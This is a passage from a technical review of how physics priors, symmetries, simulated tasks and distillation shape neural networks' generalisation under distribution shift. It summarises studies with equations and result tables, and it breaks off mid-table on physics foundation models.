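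The compared networks should also have the same coverage, meaning that none receives information about the test conditions that another lacks. Simulated examples count towards coverage, as do collocation points in the test period.

Coverage can also widen by accident. Paris' law, a standard formula for the growth of cracks, is

$$\frac{da}{dN} = C\,(\Delta K)^m,$$

where $a$ is the length of the crack, $N$ the number of loading cycles, and $\Delta K$ the range of stress at its tip. The constants $C$ and $m$ depend on the material, so engineers estimate them from data. Braun and colleagues found a study that fitted the constants of this law and of a related one to its complete dataset, and only afterwards split off the test cases. The physics-informed network therefore contained information from the test, while its purely data-driven rivals did not.

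A fair test also needs strong baselines. The most informative baseline is the same network without the prior, because any other difference between the two models could cause the gain. Only a minority of the 212 studies included this comparison. Most compared a complicated new model with a simple old one, and the five studies that combined several ways of adding physics didn't test them separately.

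Testing one piece of knowledge at a time can also mislead. When Beucler and colleagues first tried their temperature transformation alone, it seemed to do harm. It helped once they also transformed humidity, because large humidity errors had hidden the benefit.

The comparison should also include simple models. In the warm climate, linear regression had about a third of the error of the neural network with ordinary inputs, so beating that network would have proved little. A model trained in the new conditions is a useful best-case benchmark because it shows how much of the remaining error the shift caused.

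McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, show how much the choice of baseline can matter. They examined claims that machine learning solves the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. They left out physics-informed networks because standard methods were already well known to outperform them at this task. They studied speed and accuracy, but the choice of baseline can matter in the same way when testing models under distribution shift.

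McGreivy and Hakim propose two rules for comparing a new method with a standard one. The comparison should match the methods on either accuracy or running time, since almost any solver runs faster if it is allowed to be less accurate, and the standard method should be an efficient one. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 broke at least one rule. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method won seven. In one case, a network was reported to be 24 times as fast as a solver with 100 grid points, but a better solver needed only 13 points.

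The papers that made fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers often leave negative results unpublished. Only four of the 82 papers that met their criteria reported that machine learning did worse. If researchers also often leave failed tests under new conditions unpublished, the published successes will make taught knowledge look more reliable than it is, and an unfavourable result such as the one for mass-conserving river networks deserves more weight than its rarity suggests.

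## Invariance taught by altered examples and by penalties

Designers often know that some change to the input shouldn't affect the output, even when they can't write an equation for the task. They can teach a network this invariance through altered examples or a penalty, or build it into the architecture. Networks made in these different ways can reach the same training accuracy but behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

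### Two definitions

Let $g$ be a transformation, such as a quarter turn, and let $gx$ be the input $x$ after that transformation. A function $f$ is *invariant* to a set of transformations if

$$f(gx) = f(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every $g$ in the set. It is *equivariant* if

$$f(gx) = g f(x),$$

which means that the output changes in step with the input. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, give the example of a program that draws boxes around objects. If the image rotates, the boxes should rotate with it. Invariance is the special case in which $g$ leaves every output as it was.

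The transformations usually form a *group*, which means that the set includes doing nothing, that applying any two in succession has the same effect as applying a single one from the set, and that each can be undone by one in the set. For example, rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group.

An invariance also has to hold for the task. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so Kvinge and colleagues left the 9s out of their experiments with rotated digits, as did Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*.

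### Copies, penalties and shared weights

The most common method is *data augmentation*, which adds transformed copies of the training examples and gives each copy the original's label. The loss compares the network's output for each copy with that label, but not with the outputs for other copies.

A penalty makes that comparison directly. Moskalev and colleagues minimise

$$L(f) + \nu \sum_{x}\sum_{g} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|f(x) - f(gx)\|^2,$$

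where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\nu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $f$ gives the network's *logits*, the raw scores for each class before the network converts them into probabilities. This is the two-term loss again, with Abu-Mostafa's squared error for an invariance hint as the prior term.

The third method shares weights so that the property holds by construction. A simple version applies one function $h$ to every transformed copy of the input and averages the results:

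$$f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} h(gx),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of transformations in the group. Transforming $x$ only changes the order of the terms, so the average stays the same whatever the weights in $h$ are. Practical designs often reuse rotated copies of the same filter and then pool the results. Once one layer's output is exactly invariant, everything computed from it is invariant too.

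An image with only two pixels shows why the other methods give no such guarantee. Let their brightnesses be $a$ and $b$, let the transformation swap them, and let the correct output be $a + b$. If no training image has a brightness above 10, the function

$$f(a,b) = a + b + \max(0,\, a - 10)$$

is right on every training image and every swapped copy, so both the augmented loss and the penalty are zero. But it gives 17 for the image (12, 3) and 15 for (3, 12). Averaging over the swap gives 16 for both. The two outputs now agree, though the right answer is 15, so shared weights guarantee consistency on unseen inputs but not accuracy.

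Even that guarantee holds only if the computer can carry out the transformation exactly. A quarter turn moves each pixel onto another pixel, but a 45-degree turn requires interpolation between pixels. Kvinge and colleagues found that a network designed for 45-degree turns gradually lost equivariance through its layers, and they suspect that small interpolation errors add up.

### Correct labels from unequal scores

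To classify an image correctly, a network only has to give the right class the highest score (logit). Scores of 10 for "cat" and 2 for "dog" give the same label as scores of 5 and 1, although the penalty for the difference between the two sets would be 13. Moskalev and colleagues tested whether augmentation makes the scores for an image and its altered copies more alike than the labels require. They trained small networks on 10,000 handwritten digits, using either quarter turns or three sideways shifts, and measured the average difference between the scores for an image and its transformed copies.

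| Training | Accuracy, turns | Logit difference, turns | Accuracy, shifts | Logit difference, shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 96.2% | 50.8 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 93.1% | 0.01 |
| Augmentation and shared weights | 94.6% | 0 | 96.6% | 0 |

Augmentation taught the networks to give correct labels but not equal scores. Maps of the pixels that most influenced each decision also differed between orientations. For rotations, the maps' similarity was 0.17 with augmentation alone and 0.95 with the penalty, where 1 means identical. The network trained with augmentation alone had apparently learned a separate set of features for each orientation.

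Moskalev and colleagues then shifted the test data gradually from digits to pictures of clothing. The networks trained with augmentation stopped being invariant after even a slight drift. With the penalty or shared weights, the invariance error stayed low under heavy drift. In this test, the penalty kept working on data very different from the digits, even though a soft constraint does not guarantee invariance.

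That didn't always help accuracy. The networks with shared weights kept more of their original accuracy as the data drifted, and so did the penalised network for shifts, but the penalised network for turns did not. (A network that knows only digits has no right answer for a shirt, so the invariance error is the more meaningful measure here.)

The table also shows that the penalty lowered accuracy by about six percentage points for turns and three for shifts. One reason is that a network can reduce the penalty by responding less to everything. At the extreme, a network that gives the same scores for every image has a penalty of zero, just as a motionless object satisfied the constant-acceleration reward for videos.

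Moskalev and colleagues support this explanation with a proof about linear networks, but they prove only that the model's greatest sensitivity can't rise, not that its sensitivity falls in general. Suppose a linear model of the two-pixel image computes $w_1 a + w_2 b$. The penalty is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)^2(a-b)^2$. Minimising it moves weights of 3 and 1 to 2 and 2, which removes the response to a swap and leaves the response to total brightness unchanged. The evidence for a general loss of sensitivity comes from the experiments, in which all three penalties they tried made the networks much less sensitive to input changes of any kind. But they chose the penalty's strength to reach a similarity of at least 0.95, and a weaker penalty might have reduced sensitivity less.

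### Unfamiliar images

Kvinge and colleagues judged augmentation more favourably. They trained convolutional networks on digits rotated in steps of 45 degrees, then measured invariance on other kinds of images. The internal features from which the augmented networks computed their answers were far more invariant than those of untrained networks, and almost as invariant as those of networks with built-in rotation symmetry. They concluded that taught invariance carries over "mildly".

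At the output, however, the untrained networks were the most invariant, probably because random weights make the output barely change with the input. Among the trained networks, those with built-in symmetry were more invariant than the augmented ones. Moskalev and colleagues also measured drift at the output, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kvinge and colleagues compared augmentation with no training, while Moskalev and colleagues compared it with exact invariance. Both found built-in symmetry the safer choice for unfamiliar data.

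In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) ran a larger test with 18 transformations, including rotation, blur and colour changes. They pasted photographs of objects onto landscapes and trained a separate network for each transformation. Their sensitivity score is the distance between a network's features for two images that differ only in the transformation, divided by the average distance between its features for any two images, so a score of 0 means perfect invariance.

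| Test images | Trained with the transformation | Trained without any | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objects | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The invariance carried over fully to new objects in the same kind of scene, but much less of the benefit remained on ordinary photographs from the CIFAR collections. Although Speicher and colleagues describe the retained invariance as medium to high, the advantage on CIFAR-10 over networks trained without transformations was just over a quarter of its original size.

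They also show that an invariance can do harm when the task changes. They pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network to classify the photographs. The objects were irrelevant to this task, so training encouraged the network to ignore them. When they then froze its features and trained a new final layer to identify the objects, the network was right 15 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A network trained on the photographs without pasted objects reached 56 per cent.

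### Common and rare classes

Lighting affects photos of cats and lynxes in the same way, so a network that learns to ignore lighting from thousands of cat photos might also ignore it in photos of lynxes, even if it trained on only five. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this with handwritten Japanese characters, using 4,828 training images for the largest class and 5 for the smallest. They rotated each image once by a random angle, and made two more datasets, varying the background brightness in one and the stroke thickness in the other. They measured how much a network's predicted probabilities changed when they transformed new test images.

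In all three datasets, the networks were much less invariant on the rare classes. Showing the rare images more often helped somewhat but didn't close the gap, because it repeated the same few angles. The gap also remained when every class had the same number of original characters and the common classes just had more transformed versions of them. The variety of transformations therefore mattered more than the number of characters.

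Differences in training and measurement may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that invariance carries over fully to new objects. In Speicher and colleagues' data, every class came from a single photograph and had well over a thousand altered versions, so a network had to ignore the alterations to sort the images. By contrast, a network can fit five characters at five fixed angles without learning anything general about rotation. One study also measured the network's features, while the other measured its output probabilities.

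When designers know the transformation, they can apply it afresh to examples from the rare classes throughout training. For stroke thickness, this raised average accuracy across classes from 39.5 to 53.6 per cent. Zhou and colleagues also trained a second network to learn the transformation from the data, for cases where nobody can program it, and this reached 49.2 per cent. The same approach raised accuracy from 64.5 to 75.2 per cent on a collection of traffic signs with varied lighting and backgrounds, but it brought no improvement on a much larger collection covering 8,142 species. The training signal works best where designers apply it, as with collocation points for an equation.

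### A soft symmetry for particle jets

In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, Maciej Glowacki of the particle-physics laboratory CERN tested an invariance penalty on jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The prior is Lorentz symmetry, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for observers who face different ways or move at different steady speeds. Fundamental interactions obey this symmetry, but detectors have limited coverage and make errors. Recorded jets therefore obey it only approximately, which is a good reason to use a soft constraint.

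A transformer learned from 200,000 examples to distinguish W boson jets from gluon jets. The penalty was based on the difference between its output for each jet and its output for the same jet as a randomly moving observer would record it. Glowacki then replaced the W bosons with Z bosons, which produce similar jets, or with top quarks, which produce very different ones. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen boson or top jet scores higher than a randomly chosen gluon jet. Guessing gives 0.5. The ranges show the spread over three training runs.

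| Test | AUC without penalty | AUC with penalty | Accuracy without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| W against gluon (as in training) | 0.9875 ± 0.0005 | 0.9850 ± 0.0002 | 94.2% → 94.0% |
| Z against gluon | 0.9364 ± 0.0025 | 0.9429 ± 0.0078 | 76.6% → 78.4% |
| Top against gluon | 0.4177 ± 0.0495 | 0.5323 ± 0.0124 | 52.6% → 54.1% |

The scores only weakly support Glowacki's conclusion that the penalty leads to more general abstractions. The gain on Z bosons is smaller than the spread between runs. The gain on top quarks is larger, but it takes the network from worse than chance to barely better, so the penalty may have weakened a misleading feature without adding a useful one.

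The shift also tests the prior poorly. Lorentz symmetry concerns how the same jet appears to different observers, but these tests change the particle that produced the jet. A W boson that forms a jet typically decays into two quarks and a top quark into three, and the symmetry doesn't determine whether a network trained on W jets should recognise top jets. Jets faster than any in training would better test the symmetry's relevance.

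The penalised network was also less sensitive to random errors in the particles' momenta. This could be a benefit of the symmetry or the general loss of sensitivity that Moskalev and colleagues found. Comparing the network with one that has an equally strong penalty on arbitrary small changes would help separate these explanations.

### Shape and texture

Some invariances involve transformations that don't form a mathematical group because they can't be reversed. A photograph of a cat repainted in the style of Van Gogh still shows a cat, but no transformation can exactly recover the original fur. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues used repainted images to teach networks to rely on shape instead of texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or scales.

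Geirhos and colleagues began with images in which shape and texture conflict. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) gives the example of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tended to answer "elephant". The researchers then trained networks on repainted photographs, whose textures no longer indicated the class. These networks relied more on shape and also coped better with noise, blur and similar corruptions. The natural explanation was that relying on shape had made them robust.

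In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects. They trained networks on several kinds of altered images from 20 ImageNet classes, including outline drawings without texture. They then trained all the networks on ordinary photographs as well, and all reached about 87 per cent accuracy on uncorrupted photographs. For each network, the table shows how many of 100 images with conflicting shape and texture it classified by shape or by texture, and its average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption.

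| Altered training images | By shape | By texture | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Outlines | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted outlines | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Outlines, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted outlines blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Across these six networks, shape decisions and accuracy on corrupted images are almost uncorrelated (−0.04). The network trained on outlines preferred shape more strongly than the one trained on repainted photographs, but it did worse on corrupted images than the one trained without altered examples. The most robust network had only a modest preference for shape. The four more robust networks were all trained on repainted images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles made the networks robust and that the preference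 for shape was a by-product. They found the same pattern with 200 classes and larger networks.

This is a failure of relevance, one of the four premises. The outline network learned to favour shape and still did so on the conflicting images. But favouring shape didn't remove the errors that noise and blur cause, and heavy blur damages outlines too.

Further experiments suggest that the ordinary network already contained useful features but underused them. Mummadi and colleagues froze its filters and trained only the scaling and offset of its internal values on blurred images. Its accuracy on blurred images rose from 43 to 77 per cent. This isn't a fair test of robustness, because the network had trained on the same corruption, but the improvement required no new filters.

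Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether networks prefer texture at all. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, they point out that the "texture" in the conflicting images covers the background as well as the object, and often includes recognisable parts of another object. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

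Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard network kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when texture was smoothed away, but only 28 per cent when each image was cut into 36 squares and shuffled, which preserves the texture inside each square. People kept 98 per cent after smoothing and 76 per cent after shuffling. A network with the same architecture but a more modern training procedure kept 62 per cent after shuffling, so the architecture alone didn't determine the weakness. These comparisons are imperfect because smoothing leaves some texture, shuffling creates artificial edges, and some modern training procedures include similar alterations.

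The value of a preference for shape also depends on the images. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite pictures relied heavily on texture, which makes sense when the classes include fields and residential areas, while many networks for medical images relied on colour. They cite a 2024 study by Gavrikov and Keuper as evidence that neither a shape preference nor a texture preference reliably predicts how well a network generalises. *Deep Shape-Texture Statistics for Completely Blind Image Quality Evaluation* (2024) reports that Qiu and colleagues, in another 2024 study, got better results in new conditions by combining shape and texture than by using either alone.

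### What a correct symmetry is worth

Theoretical results are clearer when the symmetry holds exactly. Earlier work had reduced the upper bounds on an invariant model's error, but a smaller bound doesn't prove that the error itself is smaller. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, gave the first proof of a benefit greater than zero, for linear models whose target has the symmetry of a compact group. Compact groups include all finite groups and the rotations of a sphere.

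The two-pixel image shows where such a benefit comes from. Any linear function of the pixels has the form

$$f(a,b) = s(a+b) + d(a-b),$$

and a swap changes only the sign of the last term. Suppose the correct function is $s^*(a+b)$ and that each image is as likely as its swapped copy. Then the average of $(a+b)(a-b) = a^2 - b^2$ is zero, and the mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$(s-s^*)^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a+b)^2\big] + d^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a-b)^2\big].$$

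Averaging $f$ over the swap removes the second part and leaves the first unchanged. Noise in the training data almost always makes $d$ nonzero, so averaging yields a gain.

This case also shows why a symmetry can matter more after a shift. If the two pixels are nearly equal in training, with an average squared difference of 0.01, then $d = 0.2$ adds only 0.0004 to the error. If the average squared difference in the new conditions is 4, the same $d$ adds 0.16. Averaging removes that error completely, but it doesn't correct a wrong value of $s$. If the true function depends on which pixel is brighter, averaging also introduces a new error.

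### Built-in symmetry at large scale

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested whether building in a symmetry still helps when a network can train on many rotated copies. Their transformers predicted how rigid bodies interact. The equivariant networks needed less data, but the ordinary ones caught up when they trained on augmented data for enough passes. With equal computation, however, the equivariant networks did better at every amount the study tested. The best split of computation between a larger network and longer training also differed between the two designs.

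*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) argues that equivariance matters more as networks grow. Its networks predict the forces on atoms, and these forces must rotate with the molecule. The gap between two designs can widen if error falls faster for one of them. For example, if two networks started with the same error, and each doubling of computation cut one's error by 20 per cent and the other's by 15, the second would have nearly twice the error of the first after ten doublings.

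The same paper acknowledges that networks without built-in symmetry predict protein folding and molecular shapes well, and that equivariant networks often need complicated operations that take a lot of computation. An equivariant network's advantage per unit of computation can therefore shrink or disappear if an ordinary network runs much more efficiently on real hardware. Both scaling studies also concern physical systems in which the symmetry is exact, so their results may not apply to photographs, where a rotated scene may be much less likely than an upright one or may even have a different label.

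## Priors taught by simulated tasks and by teacher networks

A program can check an output against an equation or a symmetry and penalize any mismatch, but many useful assumptions can't be checked this way. A linguist may believe that short grammatical rules are more common than long ones, and a bank may expect the link between income and loan defaults to change gradually. Neither belief determines the right output for any particular input.

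Designers can teach a network a belief if they can simulate tasks in which it holds. They write down a probability distribution over tasks, which serves as the prior, then draw thousands or millions of tasks from it and train one network to do well on all of them.

### Predicting the next toss

Suppose a network has to predict a coin's next toss from its earlier ones. The designers expect most coins to be roughly fair, so they write a program that draws each coin's probability of heads, $p$, from Beta(2,2), whose density is $6p(1-p)$. The program tosses the coin a few times and gives the network the results. The network outputs a probability $q$ for heads, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next toss.

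Of 35,000 simulated coins, about 7,000 start with three heads, and about 5,000 of those land heads again. The network receives the same input in all 7,000 cases, so it has to give the same answer. Its average loss on them is

$$-\tfrac{5}{7}\log q - \tfrac{2}{7}\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 5/7$.

The same reasoning works for any task. Let $D$ be the data the network receives, $y$ the outcome it must predict, and $p(y \mid D)$ the frequency of $y$ among all simulated cases with those data. The average loss is

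$$-\sum_y p(y \mid D)\log q(y \mid D) = H\big(p(\cdot \mid D)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid D)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid D)\big).$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains however good the network is. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The best possible network therefore outputs

$$p(y \mid D) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unknown task, here the coin's bias. This is the Bayesian prediction, in which every possible task contributes in proportion to its probability after the data. The network learns to approximate it without ever receiving the formula for the prior or computing the integral.

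For the coins, the ideal prediction after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(h+2)/(n+4)$, which gives 5/7 after three heads in three tosses. If the designers had made every bias equally likely, the ideal prediction would be $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which gives 4/5.

Suppose the new coins land heads 99 per cent of the time. After ten heads in ten tosses, the network trained on mostly fair coins should predict 12/14, or about 0.86. Its average loss on the next toss is 0.17, three times the 0.06 it would have if it predicted the true probability. An exact Bayesian learner would correct this mistake slowly, reaching 0.99 only after 196 heads in a row.

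A trained network may never recover from a poor prior, even with more data. If the designers simulated only coins with biases between 0.3 and 0.7, the ideal predicted probability of heads stays below 0.7 however many heads come up. If they simulated at most ten tosses per coin, the prior allows a better answer after 196 tosses, but the network may not produce it because training never included a sequence that long.

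### Short logical rules

People can often learn a category such as "green or triangular" from a few examples, and they tend to prefer short rules. Rational Rules, a Bayesian model from 2008, captures this preference with a grammar that generates logical formulas and makes short ones more probable. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) sampled 10,000 categories from this grammar and trained an ordinary fully connected network on them. Each object had four yes-or-no features, so there were 16 possible objects.

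They used model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which looks for good starting weights. For each sampled category, a program trains a temporary copy of the network on some labelled objects and measures the copy's error on a test set. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy would do better. With $\alpha$ as the step size, the objective for a single training step is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big).$$

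The coin network takes the earlier tosses as input and keeps its weights fixed, while a network trained with MAML needs brief further training on each new task.

In a classic experiment, people saw nine labelled objects and then classified all 16. The meta-trained network's answers matched theirs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, close to the 0.98 of Rational Rules itself. The same network with random starting weights had an $R^2$ of zero. It gave every object a probability of 0.52, so the short training had barely changed it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary network could learn with more training.

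The network matched people much less closely on a rule that the grammar rarely generates. Objects belonged to category A if their last two features were the same, which takes a long formula to express in this grammar. The network classified all eight training objects correctly but generalized differently from people. For the object 0000, which belongs to A under the rule, people gave A a probability of 0.66 and the network gave 0.14. For 1101, which doesn't belong, people gave 0.36 and the network gave 0.79. The network's $R^2$ with human answers was 0.56, compared with 0.95 for Rational Rules.

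Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the network was trained on too few such rules. This is a general weakness of teaching by sampling, because training weights each kind of task by its probability under the prior. The network therefore approximates Bayesian inference least accurately on improbable tasks. A shift that makes such tasks common will expose errors that an exact Bayesian learner with the same prior would not make.

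### Formal languages before English

McCoy and Griffiths (2023) applied the method to language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Their prior builds languages from simple operations, such as joining and repeating, and assigns higher probability to languages that need fewer operations. They sampled languages from this prior and used MAML to train an LSTM, the kind of network used in the river studies, to predict the next symbol.

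The meta-trained LSTM was then tested on 56 languages held out of meta-training. An ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to reach the same score, while the meta-trained LSTM needed roughly the same number as the Bayesian learner. The meta-trained LSTM took at most two and a half minutes per language, and the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

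Next, McCoy and Griffiths trained both kinds of LSTM on 8.5 million words of English sentences that parents had spoken to their children. The table shows their perplexity on new sentences from the same collection. A perplexity of 20 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| English text used | Units per layer | Ordinary LSTM | Meta-trained LSTM |
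|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| Half | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| One thirty-second | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 |

The prior made almost no difference with all the text, as one would expect when the examples already provide most of the information needed. It helped more with less text.

To test sentences unlike most of the training text, McCoy and Griffiths compared grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentence. The meta-trained network did slightly better than the ordinary network on all four test collections. On two of them, much of its advantage came from sentences with repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Without those sentences, its accuracy was 73.3 per cent on one collection and 72.1 on the other, compared with 73.2 and 71.2 for the ordinary network. On these two collections, the prior therefore helped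 most with sentences that used repetition, which was one of the operations it included.

McCoy and Griffiths tried a simpler way to prepare the network, ordinary pretraining on the formal languages without the temporary copies, and found that it didn't work well.

### Did the network learn a prior?

Tarshish and colleagues (2026) dispute the result in their *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*. They argue that MAML only changes the network's starting weights. When the network later learns a new language, its loss contains no term for the prior, so nothing stops it from overfitting the examples.

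The coin example shows how a good starting point can look like a prior. Suppose a network starts by predicting heads with probability 0.5, sees three heads, and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the observed frequency of 1 at each training step. After five steps it predicts 0.70, close to the ideal 5/7 (about 0.71). After 50 steps it predicts 0.997. The network behaves like a Bayesian learner only if training stops at about the right moment.

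McCoy and Griffiths made 6 to 15 passes through the examples when the training set was small. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, error on new strings gradually rose while error on the training strings fell. They report this overfitting for all 56 languages, most visibly where few test strings had also appeared in training.

They also objected to the score, which covers only the 25 most frequent strings. In the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, a string has $n$ copies of A followed by $n$ of B, and longer strings are rarer. The score therefore leaves out strings with $n$ above 25, which make up about one in 25,000. After 1,000 training examples, with $n$ up to 16, the meta-trained network had a perfect score. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to $n = 38$, and too early for every longer string. Training on 100,000 examples raised the limit only to 45,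 whereas the Bayesian learner had found the rule, which works for any length.

An in-distribution test can't detect this failure on long strings, because strings with $n$ above 38 occur about once in five million draws. The network still generalised to strings much longer than any in its training. Because the comparison is with the Bayesian learner rather than an LSTM that had no meta-training, it doesn't show whether meta-training helped or hurt on long strings.

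Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, suggest that meta-training instead gives the network reusable mechanisms, such as counters. They found no evidence that the network learns a preference for simple languages. Meta-training on a single well-chosen language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000, which would be surprising if the benefit came from learning how probable different languages are.

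A counter that lost a little accuracy with each symbol would also fit the results on long strings, because the network would do well on short strings but predict the end of longer ones at the wrong time. If mechanisms matter most, designers should choose a few tasks that require the right computation, and they can worry less about how often each kind of task occurs.

### Tables whose rules change over time

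A prior-data fitted network, or PFN, works like the coin network. It takes a whole dataset as input and makes predictions in a single pass, with no further training. TabPFN is a PFN for tables, such as patient or loan records, that learned from millions of simulated tables.

Its simulator uses structural causal models, in which each variable is computed from its causes and some random noise. In a simulated loan table, for example, income might affect debt, and both might affect default. The simulator draws a random causal model, generates rows from it, and picks one variable as the label and others as the features.

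In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) made these causal models change over time. A second causal model takes the date as input and outputs changes to the strengths of some links in the first. The network receives labelled rows from earlier periods, with their dates, and has to predict labels in later periods.

Suppose the effect of income on default is −1.0, −0.8 and −0.6 in three successive years. A method that ignores dates would estimate about −0.8. A network trained on gradually changing tables could continue the trend and use −0.4 for the fourth year.

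Helli and colleagues' prior describes how conditions change, whereas the priors in earlier sections describe something that stays the same when they do, such as a law of motion or a symmetry. Their prior can therefore help when the relation between input and label shifts and knowing the old relation is no longer enough. But conditions have to change in the way the prior assumes. If new legislation reverses a trend overnight, a network that expects gradual change may do worse than one that ignores dates.

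On 18 datasets, the method reached an accuracy of 0.744 in later periods, compared with 0.688 for the strongest baselines. The baselines included the original TabPFN, which is the most informative comparison because its simulated tables don't drift, and several methods designed for changes over time. Helli and colleagues point out that an earlier benchmark found that none of 13 such methods consistently beat ordinary training, which makes the gain notable. However, eight of the 18 datasets were artificial problems, where the assumption of smooth change is easier to satisfy than in real records.

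Sometimes nobody can write a suitable simulator. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes learning a prior over a network's weights from a collection of existing datasets. This approach relies on the next dataset resembling those in the collection.

### Learning from a teacher's answers

The coin network has to learn the number 5/7 from individual tosses, each either heads or tails. An estimate from 100 tosses would typically be off by about 0.045. If the designers already had a network that predicted 5/7, they could train the coin network to match its output and avoid this noise. Training a *student* network to reproduce the outputs of a *teacher* is called distillation.

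For a classification task, the student minimises

$$-\sum_x \sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\log p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)$$

over a chosen set of inputs $x$. By the argument above, the loss is lowest when the student agrees with the teacher on each of them. The teacher's probabilities also contain more information than labels do. A teacher that gives a picture 70 per cent for "cat", 28 for "lynx" and 2 for "truck" reveals that it treats cats and lynxes as similar.

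Distillation can transfer an inductive bias from one architecture to another. A fully connected student lacks the shared filters of a convolutional teacher, but the teacher's outputs reflect those filters, so a student trained on those outputs may learn to behave as if it had them.

The student copies this behaviour reliably only on the inputs used for distillation. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, if all the distillation images have a brightness of 10 or less, the student can match a perfect teacher on all of them and still be wrong on brighter images.

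Designers can reduce this problem by querying the teacher on brighter images and using its answers in place of the missing labels. Collocation points offer the same advantage for an equation. Unlike an equation, which can be exactly true, the teacher may be wrong on the new images, and the student then learns its errors too.

In *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (2020), Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema tested whether such biases carry over from teacher to student. They distilled LSTMs into transformers and convolutional networks into fully connected ones. Students of convolutional teachers did better on shifted and rescaled digits than the same networks trained on labels alone, though not as well as their teachers. The students therefore acquired some of the teachers' behaviour in new conditions, but without the guarantee that comes with the teachers' architecture.

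### Models pretrained on many equations

Physics foundation models use simulated tasks on a much larger scale. A network first learns to predict simulations of many equations, and engineers then fine-tune it on the system they care about. They hope it has learned something about physics that applies beyond its training data, as the network pretrained on related versions of Burgers' equation did to some extent.

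In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five such architectures on eight equations. For each architecture, they compared a network trained from scratch with small, medium and large pretrained versions. Each network received five frames of a simulation and had to predict the next ten.

The test conditions form a grid of five speeds and five levels of complexity. Chu and colleagues varied the speed by keeping every frame of a simulation, every second frame, and so on up to every fifth. They usually varied the complexity by changing the starting pattern, for example from one blob to five. The networks trained on only three of the 25 combinations, all on the grid's diagonal: slow and simple, medium in both, and fast and complex. Training never included the slowest or fastest speed, or the lowest or highest level of complexity.

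The table gives the average relative error for two training sets of equal size, one with more simple simulations and one with more complex ones. "Damage" is a network's error under the test conditions divided by its error under the training conditions for the same equation.

| Test conditions | Error, simpler data | Error, more complex data | Damage, simpler data | Damage, more complex data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
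| As in training | 0.240 | 0.224 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New combination of familiar values | 0.298 | 0.283 | 2.46 | 2.77 |
| New complexity | 0.304 | 0.288 | 2.40 | 2.66 |
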